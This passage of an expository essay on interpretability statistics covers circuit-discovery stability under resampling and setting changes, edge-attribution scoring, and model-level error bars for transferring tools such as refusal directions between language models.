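A shared start can still be useful, because teams that want to exchange notes about the same latents could all begin from one published set of cluster centres and end up with similar dictionaries. But this agreement is much like that between two runs with the same seed, so it is poor evidence that the latents reflect something in the model. A fairer test would be to collect new activations and repeat the clustering for every run. If archetypal SAEs still agreed more than TopK SAEs that started from the same new centres, the extra agreement could be attributed to the constraint.

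## Error bars in circuit discovery and in claims about many models

A circuit is a subset of a language model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Finding one doesn't require an SAE, so the result doesn't depend on a dictionary seed, but it does depend on the sample of prompts and the search settings. Papers usually report only one circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuit can vary.

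### Scoring one connection

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. To score an edge, a researcher starts with a clean prompt such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". A corrupted version replaces the second "Tom" with a third name. The causal mediation score of edge e is

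S(e) = Y(clean prompt, with e's value taken from the corrupted prompt) − Y(clean prompt)

where Y is how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. If the swap lowers Y a lot, the edge matters for this prompt.

Exact scores take two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the scores by multiplying the change in each edge's value by the gradient, the slope of Y with respect to that value. It scores every edge at once, but assumes that Y changes linearly with the edge's value. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

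On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's exact score typically had a coefficient of variation of about 0.5 across prompts. For EAP's approximate scores it was often above 1, so the approximation adds its own noise. Averaging over prompts reduces the error. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the standard error is 10 percent of the mean for 100 prompts and 3 percent for 1,000.

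### How a cutoff magnifies small changes

A circuit search keeps the edges with the highest averages and drops the rest, so a tiny change in an average near the cutoff can add or remove an edge. A 10 percent standard error can therefore change the circuit, though it would be good enough for many other purposes.

Suppose the cutoff is 1.00 and every average has a standard error of 10 percent. An edge with a true average of 2.00 passes in almost every sample, while one at exactly 1.00 passes half the time. If a model has ten strong edges and 20 right at the cutoff, the circuits found from two samples of prompts will share, on average, the ten strong edges and five of the others. Together they will contain about 25 different edges, so their Jaccard index is about 15/25, or 0.60. Changes of a few percent in the averages are enough to produce this difference.

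Many search methods also remove edges that no longer connect to anything, so removing one borderline edge can cause others to be removed too. Using more prompts helps because fewer edges are then close enough to the cutoff for sampling noise to move them across it. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more consistent as the number of data points grew.

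Another remedy is to report that some edges are borderline. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search with random parts of the data deleted, keeps the components that are selected often enough, and abstains on the doubtful ones. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports how often each edge appears across a family of settings, which is similar to a reappearance probability for a latent. Those frequencies apply only to the chosen family.

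### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks. Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task in the example above. In subject–verb agreement (SVA), the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and in Greater-Than it must give a year later than one in the prompt.

For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generator. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

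| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| SVA | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
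| | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

The average bootstrap overlap is 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only the last row passes, and the search there appears to have returned a single edge each time.

GPT-2 small on IOI is the most informative case, because its circuits usually agree with the full model. Each has about 20 edges, so an overlap of 0.67 means two circuits share 16 edges and each has four that the other lacks. Several of the Llama circuits disagree with the full model on most prompts. Their instability matters less, since they wouldn't explain the model's behaviour even if they were stable.

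New datasets gave more consistent circuits than the bootstrap did. This is odd because a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new sample of the same size, so the two should vary by similar amounts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to shifts in the prompts. But for Llama on IOI, circuit error was also much lower with new datasets (0.15) than with the bootstrap (0.66), so something besides the draw of prompts probably differed, perhaps the size or source of the datasets.

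Some of the instability comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out that EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even steps where the edge's value barely changes. Their method, CEAP, weights the slope at each step by how much the value changed. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, using the same amount of compute.

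### Settings matter more than the draw of prompts

A bootstrap interval is computed with the search settings fixed. When Méloux and colleagues changed those settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, some of the resulting circuits shared almost no edges. On Greater-Than, a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 had an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. On IOI, a circuit of six edges and one of nine shared one edge. The two circuits in each pair had nearly the same circuit error, so the error gave no reason to prefer either one.

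They also varied several settings at once on GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches were consistent about which edges to exclude. But only four edges appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits, according to the published list of frequencies (the accompanying caption says seven).

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compares variation from prompt sampling with variation from analysts' choice of settings. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings and prompt samples for GPT-2 small on IOI, and 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, such as whether early or late layers contribute most and how many edges are involved. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2 percent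 of the time. Fixing the seed that selects the prompts lowered this only to 73.1 percent, while fixing the measure used to evaluate circuits lowered it to 59.4 percent. An error bar based on resampled prompts would therefore leave out nearly all of the disagreement between analysts in this study.

Mahale's overlap figures are low partly because the circuits differ widely in size. The median pair shares 4 percent of its edges, but 2,492 of the circuits have 10 edges and 2,692 have at least 5,000. A circuit from the first group can't have an overlap above 0.2 percent with one from the second, and such pairs make up nearly a quarter of the total. Even among circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs differed on which layers contribute most.

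### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap is a serious problem only if the circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with low overlap often work the same way. They studied five Pythia models on a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using groups of common and rare tokens. Even when two searches used the same group, the overlap between their circuits fell from 0.795 on the smallest model to 0.385 on the largest.

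On every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Of the edges found in every group, 57 to 82 percent appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with 1 to 2 percent of those found in only one group. The circuits thus have a stable core surrounded by edges that vary, much like the stable and unstable latents of a dictionary. It is fairly safe to claim that the model uses the core, but not to make claims about a single edge outside it.

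Mahale found almost no agreement in how different circuits function (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance), and so disputes that they are interchangeable. The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the settings fixed, while Mahale mostly compared different settings.

The circuit found can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each sentence and found that, on GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement (SVA) sentences fell into two groups that shared almost no templates. In one test, they used a circuit from one sentence to try to push the model towards a plural verb in another, but it pushed the model towards the singular. Averaging over many templates could produce a circuit that is stable under resampling but describes a mixture of mechanisms.

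### Repeating a circuit search

Circuits are easier to compare than dictionaries because their edges have fixed identities. The edge from the ninth attention head of a given layer to the output is the same edge in every search, so comparing circuits doesn't require matching edges by similarity or choosing a cosine cutoff.

Repeating the search also usually takes less compute. With EAP, a team can rescore every edge on a new sample of prompts without training anything, which makes 100 resamples practical. Training 96 dictionaries takes far more compute. Reporting one EAP circuit without resampling is therefore harder to justify than reporting a single dictionary.

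The advantage depends on the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect on the model's output. Their searches took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited them to three draws per group of tokens. That averages almost ten GPU-hours for each of the 75 circuits in their main experiment, close to the 12 hours that Korznikov and colleagues needed to train one SAE.

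None of these reruns retrain the language model itself, so a claim about how language models in general solve a task also needs a sample of models.

### Pairs that share a model

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this general kind in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They tested whether an interpretability tool built for one model also works in another. One tool was a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. They found this direction in a source model, used a linear map to transfer it to a target model, and measured recovery, which is the transferred direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target's own direction.

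With a map fitted on ordinary questions, average recovery was 54 percent. The study used 11 models, which form 110 ordered pairs, and 100 of the pairs had a target suitable for the refusal test. The uncertainty depends on what one imagines repeating:

| What varies | Range for the 54 percent average |
|---|---|
| The prompts used to find the direction and fit the map (five seeds) | 53 to 55 |
| The pairs, treated as independent (95 percent interval) | 47 to 59 |
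| The models (95 percent interval) | 37 to 70 |

The last interval is nearly three times as wide as the one above it because pairs share models, just as pairs of dictionaries share dictionaries. An invented example with four models shows the effect. Suppose recovery depends only on the target:

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 20 | – | 60 | 80 |
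| C | 20 | 40 | – | 80 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 60 | – |

The average is 50. Treating the 12 entries as independent gives a standard error of 6.7. But the table contains only four independent values, one for each target, and the standard error of the average of 20, 40, 60 and 80 is 12.9. In the real study, each refusal target appears with ten sources. If recovery depended entirely on the target, the pair-level standard error would be too small by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. The actual factor is between two and three for most of the results, which is consistent with recovery depending strongly but not entirely on the target. Average recovery ranged from 12 to 81 percent across targets and from 28 to 69 percent across sources.

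Armstrong and colleagues calculate the wider interval by drawing 11 models with replacement and weighting each pair by how often its source and target were drawn. A draw that leaves out a difficult target also leaves out all of that target's pairs, which almost never happens when individual pairs are resampled. Mahale follows the same principle by resampling the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit instead of the 28.6 million pairs they form.

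The choice of interval affects some of the conclusions. For a tool that picks correct answers on ARC, a set of science questions, average recovery was 16 percent. The pair-level interval of 2 to 30 percent suggests a small but real effect, but the model-level interval of −23 to 46 percent includes zero. When the map for the refusal direction also used 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovery rose to 102 percent. The pair-level interval of 101 to 104 percent would suggest that borrowed directions work slightly better than the target's own, but the model-level interval of 99 to 107 percent doesn't support that because it includes 100.

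Even the wider interval may be too narrow for a claim about models in general. Nine of the 11 models come from three families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and models in a family share much of their design and training. If they also respond alike to borrowed tools, the study has closer to five independent units than 11. All the seeds also used the same evaluation prompts, so the intervals leave out variation from the choice of prompts. Testing models from new families would help much more than adding seeds, which would barely narrow the model-level interval.
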